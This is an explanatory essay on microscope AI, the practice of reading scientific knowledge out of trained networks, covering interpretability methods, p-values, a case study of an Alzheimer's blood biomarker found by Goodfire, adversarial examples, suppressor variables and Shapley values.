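# Telling true world knowledge from artifacts in patterns read out of neural networks

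## Reading knowledge out of a trained network

Microscope AI is an approach to discovery in which researchers train a neural network to predict some body of data and then study its internals to find out what it learned. They do not deploy the network as an agent that takes its own actions. A neural network is a computer program that acquires its behaviour by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some neural networks can predict a protein's shape from its sequence, which no human can do unaided, so they may contain knowledge about proteins that biologists lack. But a pattern that researchers read out of a network can also come from a peculiarity of the data or from the method of reading, and much of the difficulty lies in determining where a pattern came from.

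### The origin of microscope AI

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gave the idea its familiar form. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that worked on interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it contained his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Nick Cammarata coined the idea's name. Olah credits much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, whose *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017) argued for interfaces that let people work directly with the representations inside models.

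The motive in 2019 was safety. Olah thought that people worried about advanced AI had accepted too readily that it must take the form of agents, with the dangers that brings. If a network only made predictions and people only inspected it, any actions would be left to them. Hubinger's post distinguishes such a microscope from an "oracle" or "tool" AI, which people use for its output. Google Translate is a tool in this sense because people want its translations. The corresponding microscope would be an interface for exploring the linguistic knowledge implicit in Google Translate. Olah had already made a similar comparison in *Visualizing Representations* (2015), where he likened pictures of a network's internals to the view through a telescope, from which we learn something about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars.

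Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a two-step procedure. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools to check that the model is not itself pursuing goals. They then use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. Hubinger left open whether prediction can be cleanly separated from pursuing goals, and how hard it would be to extract what a strong predictor knows. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents. He also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved to roughly human performance, and after that to move towards concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. If he is right, networks become harder to read at the point where they start to hold knowledge that is new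 to science.

Since then the emphasis has moved from safety to science. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe microscope AI as training a network to model a data set and then applying interpretability techniques "to gain insight into any (potentially novel) predictors it discovers". This definition does not involve agents, and a predictor need not cause the outcome it predicts. Sharkey and colleagues are optimistic because networks can handle nonlinear relationships and very large data sets of mixed kinds, whereas older statistical methods tend to assume linear relationships and cannot cope with such data sets. Their examples include previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells, and chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters.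 Chess is a favourable case, however, because AlphaZero trained on games of chess, which are also what the grandmasters want to understand. In medicine or biology there is nearly always a gap between the data and what they record.

### Weights, activations and layers

The rest of this account uses an imaginary example in which a hospital group trains a network to estimate, from a chest X-ray, a patient's chance of developing heart failure within five years.

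Each radiograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. These are the input variables. The network consists of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. Every number in the new list comes from one unit, or neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a fixed factor, adds the products and a constant together, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. A neuron with factors 2 and −1 and a constant of zero that receives the numbers 3 and 4 therefore produces 2; if it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2 and it produces 0. The factors are the weights of the network. The numbers that the neurons produce are its activations. If *x* is the list that enters a layer, *W* the table of weights, *b* the list of constants and *f* the function, the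 activations are

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*).

Training starts with random weights. The network makes a prediction, and a training program compares it with what happened to the patient and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the weights stop changing, so they are the same for every radiograph, while the activations differ from one radiograph to the next. Nobody decides what a given neuron should respond to, so the trained network needs interpreting.

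Most reading methods work on activations, the numbers that a layer's neurons produce. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons form a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space. Here, a feature means a direction or a single neuron that researchers take to stand for something. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) proposes defining a feature more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, but the field has not settled on a formal definition.

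Many neurons stand for more than one thing. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions almost at right angles to one another. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The features interfere with each other a little, but this does little harm as long as few of them are present at once.

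### Four reading methods

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property of each input from a network's activations. To test whether the radiograph network represents age, they collect its activations for patients whose ages they know and train the probe to tell those over sixty from the rest. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights give a direction in the activations that corresponds to the property. Probes can find only properties that somebody thought to label beforehand, which limits their use for discovery. Sharkey and colleagues add that a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not whether the network uses it.

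Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. In a common version it computes a long list *z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *e*), rebuilds the activations as *ĥ* = *Dz* + *d*, and adjusts its own weights (the tables *E* and *D* and the constants *e* and *d*) to make the quantity

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

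as small as possible. The part before the plus sign penalises a poor reconstruction. The part after it penalises the use of many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of *D* is one entry in the dictionary, a direction in the activations. For each input, an SAE outputs the short list of features that are active and the strength of each. The features come without names. A person or a language model has to supply these, usually by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active and guessing what they have in common. SAEs are therefore the natural instrument for finding something nobody was looking for, at the price of an extra act of guesswork.

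Attribution scores each input variable or feature for its effect on a single output of the model, such as one patient's high risk estimate. For a radiograph, the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the image. Some methods calculate how much the estimate would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter, while others blank out a patch of the image and run the network again. Scores of the first kind only approximate the effect of a large change.

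To intervene on a model, researchers change an activation, a weight or an input and record how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a language model with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Researchers run the model on the Italian prompt, copy some of its activations into the run on the French one, and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, those activations carry information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot locate what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Because an intervention measures the effect of a change, it gives evidence of cause and effect, whereas a probe gives only correlation. However, the causes and effects are all inside the model. Changing the activation that goes with a shadow on a radiograph is different from treating the patient.

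### From phenomenon to interpretation

Suppose an SAE finds a feature in the radiograph network that is active when there is a faint shadow near the base of the left lung, and the researchers announce that the shadow is an early sign of heart failure. Their claim depends on a chain of five links: the phenomenon (the disease process in patients), the data that record it, the model that learned from the data, the method used to read the model, and the human interpretation of the method's output. An error can enter at any link, and later links cannot correct it.

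The data can misrepresent the phenomenon. For example, hospitals take radiographs only of people whom somebody thought worth examining, and patients who fall ill elsewhere may appear in the records as healthy. A model can then fit the data without capturing the underlying process. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) collect several cases in *From Observation to Insight*. Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits, probed them, and found that they predicted the paths accurately without having learned Newtonian mechanics. In networks trained on gene activity in single cells, attention patterns (which show how strongly the network links one gene with another) reflected which genes are active together, not which genes regulate which. By contrast, SAEs applied to protein models such as ESM-2 recovered features that match binding sites and structural motifs. Biologists already knew of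 these, so the result supports the method more than it adds to biology.

Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability is about interpreting "the model, not the world", and that explanatory structure has to enter during training because nobody can simply extract it afterwards. Their cases seem to me moderate evidence for this at most. They show that a network can predict well without representing the mechanism, so that someone who looks inside may find nothing, or may mistake co-activity for regulation. They do not show that every good predictor lacks the mechanism. Olah took the contrary view that understanding a model also requires understanding the data it works on. He may well be right about the data, but the data are one step removed from the phenomenon, and the telescope comparison leaves out that step.

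In the last steps of the chain, the reading method can introduce patterns of its own (an SAE, for instance, never rebuilds the activations exactly), and people can misname what it returns. *Glyph* (2026), a system for reading concepts out of clinical data, tests the names by accepting an interpretation of a concept only if it reaches at least 75% accuracy in a discrimination test. Among concepts from radiology reports, 88.6% passed, and at two outside sites 76.6% and 86.7% of the interpretations still held. Its developers had expected high rates because the reports describe clinical findings explicitly. These figures are good evidence that the names fit the concepts, but they don't test the earlier steps. For models of tables, graphs, time series and other structured data, *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) reports "no validated route" known to its authors from what the models capture to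 reliable explicit knowledge.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

*Glyph*'s developers interpreted only those concepts that had at least one significant association with a future disease. An association is significant when its p-value falls below a threshold researchers have chosen, often 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis is that the effect a researcher is looking for does not exist; in the radiograph example, it is that the shadow feature has no connection with later heart failure.

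One way to calculate the p-value is to shuffle the labels. Suppose the records cover 1,000 patients, 100 of whom later developed heart failure, and the feature is on average 0.3 units more active in those 100 than in the rest. If the null hypothesis holds, the "heart failure" labels are unrelated to the feature's activity. A computer therefore assigns the 100 labels to patients at random, measures the gap again, and repeats this 10,000 times. If 200 of the random assignments give a gap of 0.3 or more, the p-value is 200/10,000, or 0.02.

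A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the null hypothesis is true, because that chance also depends on how plausible the connection was to begin with. If a researcher tests many features at a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty of those with no real connection will pass by luck, and an SAE may supply thousands of features. A p-value also bears only on the null hypothesis being tested. For example, staff may X-ray the frailest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the "shadow" may just be how portable images look. The feature would then be correlated with later heart failure in sample after sample, with a tiny p-value, even though the shadow had nothing to do with the heart.

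## Three explanations for the same pattern

The shadow that the SAE found in the radiograph network has three possible explanations. It may be real structure, if early heart failure leaves a faint mark near the base of the lung and the network learned to recognise it. It may be a spurious correlation, if the network learned the look of images from a portable machine, which is present in the radiographs but has nothing to do with the heart. Or it may be a method artifact, if the network learned no such pattern and the SAE produced the feature itself by forcing every activation into a limited dictionary.

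The explanations differ in what has to be true of the phenomenon, the data and the network:

| | Phenomenon | Data | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real structure | The regularity holds | The data record it | The network learned it, and the method reports it correctly |
| Spurious correlation | The regularity does not hold | The data contain it anyway, by chance or because of how people collected them | The network learned it, and the method reports it correctly |
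| Method artifact | Open | Open | The network did not learn it; the reading method produced it |

The last column is the same for real structure and for a spurious correlation, so nobody can tell the two apart by examining the network alone, however good the method. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend SAEs both for finding unknown predictors of health and for finding spurious correlations in existing predictive models. An SAE returns the same kind of result in both cases. If a pattern is a method artifact, it may or may not exist in the world. For example, an SAE feature could correspond to a shadow that the network never learned to detect, but early heart failure could still happen to cause that shadow.

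### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes a pattern for which all three explanations are worth considering. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, and Prima Mente, which develops AI for brain diseases, studied how a neural network detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

Blood plasma contains short pieces of DNA that cells release, often when they die. Prima Mente trained a network called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for one DNA letter or for a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses. Researchers then trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations for plasma DNA to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. The 81 people came from an Oxford University study. About half had a diagnosis,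 and they were similar to the controls in age and sex. Earlier research had tied the disease to changes in methylation, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on those changes.

Goodfire began with probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes recovered the length and methylation of single DNA fragments accurately and their position in the genome less well. To find out which of these signals the classifier used, the team combined an SAE on the same layer with attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

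The researchers then tested the idea directly on the blood data. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments below a certain size, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 candidates it picked at least 90 times. They used these to build a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability, and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

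Goodfire reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen control, a person without the disease. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every patient above every control gives 1. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's disease, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one control, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly.

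| What the classifier used | People tested | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | OPTIMA | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | OPTIMA | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | OPTIMA | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All of these | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier | Parkinson's data set | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result, and with only 25 people the intervals are very wide. The interval for fragment length starts just above chance and overlaps the interval for methylation from 0.56 to 0.79, so the evidence that length generalises better is weak. Goodfire takes the failure on Parkinson's disease as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had picked up a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were handled would probably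 fail on the Parkinson's data too.

The report itself gives the most important caveat, that interpretability shows what drives the model's predictions, "not whether those features reflect underlying disease biology or artifacts of data ...". Goodfire's marketing is less careful. Its *Life Sciences* page calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come out of taking apart a large general-purpose network. This is a company's own account of work for a customer. Outsiders would also find the work hard to repeat from the beginning because Prima Mente trained Pleiades on proprietary data, according to the preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*.

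Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was underway, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* promises a publication. Neither company appears to have published a larger test by early October 2026. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is being used in a clinical study called SANDBOX at 15 British sites, but that study concerns the whole network, which could succeed whether or not fragment length matters. The abstract of a conference paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks with cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's disease or fragment length.

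### Evidence that would favour each explanation

The lengths of DNA fragments in plasma partly reflect how DNA is packed in cells, where it winds around clusters of proteins called histones. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 letters wrap around each cluster and a linker protein stabilises another 20 or so. Enzymes cut the unprotected DNA in between, so the most common fragment in plasma is about 167 letters long. Goodfire found that Pleiades' activations arrange fragments by length along a U-shaped curve, and that its curvature is unusual near 147 and 167 letters, although the report describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. This suggests that Pleiades learned something true about DNA. But DNA also winds around histones in healthy people, so the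 curve is not evidence that Alzheimer's disease changes fragment length.

*Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients and healthy elderly people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but the patients had significantly less of it at the peaks near 166 and 500 letters. This supports the view that the pattern reflects real structure, though it also makes Goodfire's finding somewhat less novel. Better support would be the same difference in a new cohort where one laboratory drew, stored and processed everyone's blood in the same way, without knowing who was ill.

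Identical handling matters because handling alone changes fragment length. Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, extracted DNA from a single pool of plasma with seven commercial kits and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. Among 219 clinical samples, short fragments made up a median of 91.1% of the DNA in those processed promptly and 82.5% in archived ones, probably because blood cells in the archived samples had burst and released intact DNA into the plasma. Three ways of collecting the blood made no significant difference. Meals also have an effect. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the share of short fragments rose half an hour after eating and then showed the opposite trend after two hours. If a memory clinic took blood from patients before breakfast and from controls after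 lunch, a classifier could learn that difference.

Goodfire tried to guard against such effects by replacing each measurement with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. The ranks stay the same if a kit lengthens all fragments alike, but ranking doesn't remove the effect of a step that changes some regions more than others. The case for a spurious correlation would therefore be strong if the classifier could tell healthy people apart by how their samples were handled, or if its AUROC fell to 0.5 when all samples were handled the same way.

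A method artifact would affect the nine SAE features but leave the simple classifier largely unaffected, since Goodfire computed that classifier from the blood data and took only some size thresholds from Pleiades. Longer fragments are also longer inputs, so even a network with random weights might carry information about length, and an SAE might then find length features whatever Pleiades had learned. To support this explanation, researchers would have to find much the same nine features in a network with random weights or in a classifier trained on shuffled diagnoses. Goodfire's account of how Pleiades detects the disease would then fail, but the AUROC of 0.78 would still hold.

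For now, a real difference in fragment length is a reasonable hypothesis supported by two exploratory studies, but sample handling is a serious alternative explanation.

### Instruments and invisible patterns

The difference between the extraction kits is real and should reappear if the experiment is repeated. A network trained on samples from several kits could learn it correctly. For a biochemist studying extraction, it would be real structure, but for someone studying Alzheimer's disease, it would be a source of spurious correlations. The definitions therefore work only once someone has specified which phenomenon the claim is about.

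The philosopher Cameron Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) describes artefacts as systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when instruments interact with the world. A train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener will conclude that the horn itself changed. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed. Similarly, when an engineer rebuilds a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump, however many waves there are. In a heart recording, the overshoot may help mark off the phases of a beat, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could lead to a serious mistake. Buckner argues that whether such a pattern counts as an error can depend on the purpose, and that nobody can use it responsibly without knowing where it came from.

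Buckner's "artefact" is broader than "method artifact" as defined here, and one of his examples does not fit the table. Some image-generating networks leave a checkerboard pattern in their pictures, which researchers traced to a setting in the networks' design. The networks did not learn this pattern, and no reading method produced it. Someone using a network to study the world can still reasonably class it with method artifacts, because we learn as little about the world from it as from an error in the reading method.

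Predictive patterns that people cannot see are harder to place. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it; in a well-known case a panda became a gibbon. Many researchers took this to mean that networks latch on to noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks respond to something in the photographs that is predictive but fragile. They use "feature" more broadly than this account does, for any function *f* that assigns a number to an input *x*. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and with *f* scaled to an average of zero, a feature is useful if

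average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature with an average of 0.4 that an adversary can push down to −0.1 is useful but not robust.

To find out whether such features occur in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a randomly chosen class, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat" and still look like a dog. A new network trained on these pictures classified unaltered test images well. The visible content of the training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, so the new network must have learned from the tiny alterations.

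Buckner recounts the objection that the first network's knowledge leaked into the second through the labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that only non-robust features could have leaked. The reply seems sound, since whatever leaked worked on photographs held out from the whole process. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every adversarial example, and the debate continues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to the way networks pack features together.

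The experiment makes a method artifact or a chance regularity very unlikely for at least some of these patterns. It cannot separate real structure from a spurious correlation, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. If the photographers had tended to use one kind of camera for cats, the camera's traces would pass the test as easily as fur. A pattern that people cannot see may still be real. Buckner points out that many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most humans. He proposes treating predictive patterns that people cannot make sense of with more suspicion if they are artifacts, until somebody has a theory of how they arise.

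### Overlap between the explanations

If a claim about one phenomenon is worded precisely, the pattern behind it is either real structure or a spurious correlation, not both, because the regularity either holds or does not. Claims are seldom that precise. Suppose people with Alzheimer's disease eat less regularly than others. The lengths of their DNA fragments might then differ from other people's in every cohort, however careful the laboratory. Fragment length would predict Alzheimer's disease even though the disease does not change how DNA breaks.

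More than one explanation can apply to the same pattern. Some of Goodfire's 11 measurements may reflect the death of brain cells while others reflect storage time. A single feature can also respond to both a real signal and an artifact, as when the shadow feature responds to early heart failure and to portable machines. Researchers then have to work out how much of its predictive power comes from each.

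Method artifacts can mix with what a network really learned in the same way. The nine features from Pleiades all respond to a single quantity, fragment length, with different degrees of precision. Pleiades may well represent length, but the number of features may partly result from the SAE, and a dictionary of a different size might have returned four or twenty.

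## Faithful to the model or true of the world

Suppose further tests showed that Pleiades represents fragment length and that the classifier relies on it. Goodfire's account would then be faithful, meaning correct about what the model computes. It might still not be true of the world, meaning correct about the phenomenon, because storage or extraction alone could have caused the difference in lengths between the two groups.

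An unfaithful reading of a network can also lead to a true belief about the world. A heat map for the radiograph network might be brightest over the heart, leading a cardiologist to conclude that an enlarged heart often precedes heart failure. That conclusion is correct, but the network may have relied on the letters that a portable machine prints in the corner of the image, and the heat map may highlight the heart only because the method favours strong edges.

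### Model audit and scientific inference

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace many disputes over reading methods to a confusion between two goals. A model audit checks the model itself, for example for bugs or compliance with legal standards, while scientific inference uses the model to learn about the phenomenon. An auditor judges the model sceptically against some standard, and may feed it impossible radiographs to see what it does. A scientist has to trust that the model contains something she doesn't know, and she can't learn about patients from its behaviour on impossible radiographs. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want several rounds of audit before anyone relies on a model for inference.

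That trust also needs support from outside the model. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls doubt about the connection between a model and its phenomenon "link uncertainty". According to Freiesleben and colleagues, she holds that people can learn about the world through a machine-learning model as long as they can assess this uncertainty. For the radiograph network, a study that found the same shadow in patients who had all been imaged on one machine would reduce link uncertainty, but a perfect account of every weight would not reduce it.

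In older scientific models the link is easier to see because each part of the model stands for a part of the phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills and mathematical skills go together. She has data on pupils in Portuguese schools, who receive grades from 0 to 20, and fits a straight line:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

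The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese. Each additional point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in maths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the assumptions behind the line hold, Laura can read her answer directly from the model.

She then trains a neural network on all the attributes in the data, such as age and parents' education. The average squared error on pupils held out from training falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from about 4 grade points to about 3. But no weight in the network corresponds to the 0.77. Whether a large weight raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on all the other weights. Nothing in ordinary training forces a unit to match a part of the world, and some techniques discourage this. Dropout, for instance, switches off random units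 during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

Some researchers think the parts of a network correspond to real things, and that these correspondences can be found with enough searching. One argument is that human concepts are close to the best way of dividing up the world, so a learning algorithm will rediscover them. Many units in image networks do respond to recognisable concepts, which supports this view. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this association but deny that it makes a unit a representation of the concept. Other units usually respond to the same concept, and a single unit often responds to several. For example, one unit in a well-studied image network is active for cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Changing a unit also generally doesn't change the prediction as changing the concept would, although they note an exception in networks that generate images.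 They conclude that analysing single elements is a "hopeless enterprise".

That verdict seems too strong for features in the sense used here. The evidence for it mostly concerns single units in image networks, whereas SAEs learn directions that many units share, and they have recovered features that match known binding sites in proteins. The objection about the effects of changing a unit is more serious, because a feature could match a concept very well and still have little effect on the network's output.

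### Property descriptors

Freiesleben and colleagues propose to treat the model as a representation only when taken as a whole. Statistical decision theory specifies what an ideal model would represent. Let *X* be the input variables and *Y* the outcome. Of all possible predictors, the one with the smallest average squared error is

*m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*],

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given". It is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, and so one aspect of P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. A property descriptor is a calculation on a model that would return the exact answer to a scientist's question if the model were ideal. It must also be continuous, so that a nearly ideal model gives a nearly correct answer.

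Laura's question is what maths grade to expect from a pupil when she knows only the Portuguese grade, *X*ₚ. Her network also uses the other attributes, so she has to average them out:

E[*Y* | *X*ₚ = *x*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ = *x*ₚ].

Suppose the network predicts a maths grade of 12 for half of the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese, and a 9 for the other half. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 12 is then the average, 10.5. This average must cover only pupils who plausibly have that grade. If Laura set every pupil's Portuguese grade to 12 and left the other attributes alone, she would include combinations that rarely occur, and she would learn little about real pupils from the network's predictions for them.

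Laura regards the Portuguese grades as noisy, because pupils have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. She therefore adds copies of the data with those grades shifted by one, two or three points in either direction. She finds that maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only when the Portuguese grade is between about 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few pupils and the confidence intervals are wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the difference between her network and the ideal predictor. The interval that includes this error assumes that the training procedure would arrive at the ideal predictor on average over many training sets, which nobody can test.

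Laura could have skipped the network and averaged the pupils' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model where there is a more reliable way to compute the answer. They expect the approach to help when inputs are easy to collect and outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future. The radiograph network fits, since hospitals have plenty of images but must wait five years to learn who fell ill. But a shadow in an image doesn't correspond to any particular pixel, and Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to translate between questions about shadows and questions about pixels.

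A perfect property descriptor would still leave some link uncertainty, because P(*Y* | *X*) describes the distribution the data came from, including the way hospitals collected them. The look of a portable image may really help predict heart failure in that distribution, and a descriptor would correctly show this. Property descriptors also show associations, which may not be causal.

### Suppressor variables

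An input variable can matter a great deal to a model without carrying any information about the outcome on its own, even when the model is ideal and the data are unbiased. Suppose that *y* is +1 for patients who will develop heart failure and −1 for those who will not, and that the two groups are equally large. The network receives two numbers. The brightness at the base of the lung, *x*₁, depends on the disease and on the exposure of the image, *d*. The brightness of an empty corner, *x*₂, depends only on the exposure:

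*x*₁ = *y* + *d*,  *x*₂ = *d*.

The exposure averages zero and is independent of the disease. Nobody can predict heart failure from *x*₂, and *x*₁ gives only a blurred signal because the exposure varies. Together they give a perfect prediction, since

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *y* + *d* − *d* = *y*.

No other weighted sum recovers *y* exactly. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the output is *w*₁*y* + (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*d*, which equals *y* for every patient only if *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1. The corner's weight is therefore as large in magnitude as the lung's.

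Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. Unlike a spuriously correlated feature, it has no correlation with the outcome. Using it improves the network's predictions, which would be just as accurate in another hospital as long as exposure affected both places on the image in the same way. A method that reports the weight of −1 is faithful to the network, but it is a mistake to interpret that weight as a sign that dark corners go with heart failure.

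Suppressors can even outweigh informative variables. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a more general version in which the noise in the two variables has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. The best weight for the suppressor is then −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the informative variable. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, that factor is −1.01. They also derived formulas for the scores that common methods assign. For the two brightness readings, the results are:

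| Method | Score for the corner, *x*₂ |
|---|---|
| Weight, or gradient of the output | −1 |
| Shuffle *x*₂ among patients and measure the rise in squared error | 2 × variance of *d* |
| Fix *x*₂ and average the output over everyone's *x*₁ (partial dependence) | −*x*₂ |
| Average the output over patients who have that *x*₂ | 0 |
| Covariance of *x*₂ with the output (the "Pattern" method) | 0 |

The second row follows because shuffling gives each patient another patient's exposure, *d*′. The output becomes *y* + *d* − *d*′, and the average of (*d* − *d*′)² is twice the variance of *d*. The fourth row is Laura's property descriptor, which gives zero, as Pattern does, because both account for how the inputs vary together in real patients.

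A common way to check an attribution method is to delete the variables it scores highly and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Deleting *x*₂ does make them worse, so a method that gives it a high score passes. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, therefore do not accept such checks as evidence of correctness. As a minimum for scientific discovery, they require a method to give nonzero scores only to variables statistically associated with the outcome. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees a high score for age may mistake age for a risk factor.

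*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested how often attribution methods make this mistake. The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels at each of several signal strengths. An image's class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. Any importance assigned to the right half of the image was therefore misleading. When the signal was strong, linear classifiers learned to tell the classes apart almost perfectly. Most of the methods tested, including the model's weights, shuffling, SHAP and LIME, assigned significant importance to the upper right corner. Some gave it much more importance than the lower left, which only the class affected.

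AUROC measured how well each method ranked informative pixels above uninformative ones. The medians for LIME and shuffling stayed around 0.6 even with a strong signal, while Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. The result is convincing evidence that a high importance score does not show an association with the outcome. It is weaker evidence that Pattern is a good tool for discovery, because Pattern measures how each pixel varies with the model's output, which is close to the test's definition of importance. For data this simple, a researcher could also compare the pixels with the labels directly, without training a classifier.

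Requiring an association is also too strict for some discoveries. Suppose two genes are each active in half of all people, independently of each other, and a disease occurs in exactly those people who have only one of the two active. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it completely. A method that met the requirement would give both genes a score of zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues excluded such interactions from their analysis.

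### Two kinds of Shapley value

SHAP, one of the methods in that test, builds on Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are the input variables and the payoff is one prediction. The calculation reveals the variables one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages over every order in which they could appear. With *M* variables, the value for variable *i* is

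φᵢ = (1/*M*!) × the sum over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of variables revealed before *i* and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only those are known. There are two ways to define *v*(*S*) for a model *f*:

observational: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ]

interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ)]

The observational version averages the prediction over people who have the known values. The interventional version sets the known values by hand and draws the rest from the whole population, whether or not the combination makes sense. The "do" refers to an intervention on the model's inputs, not on people.

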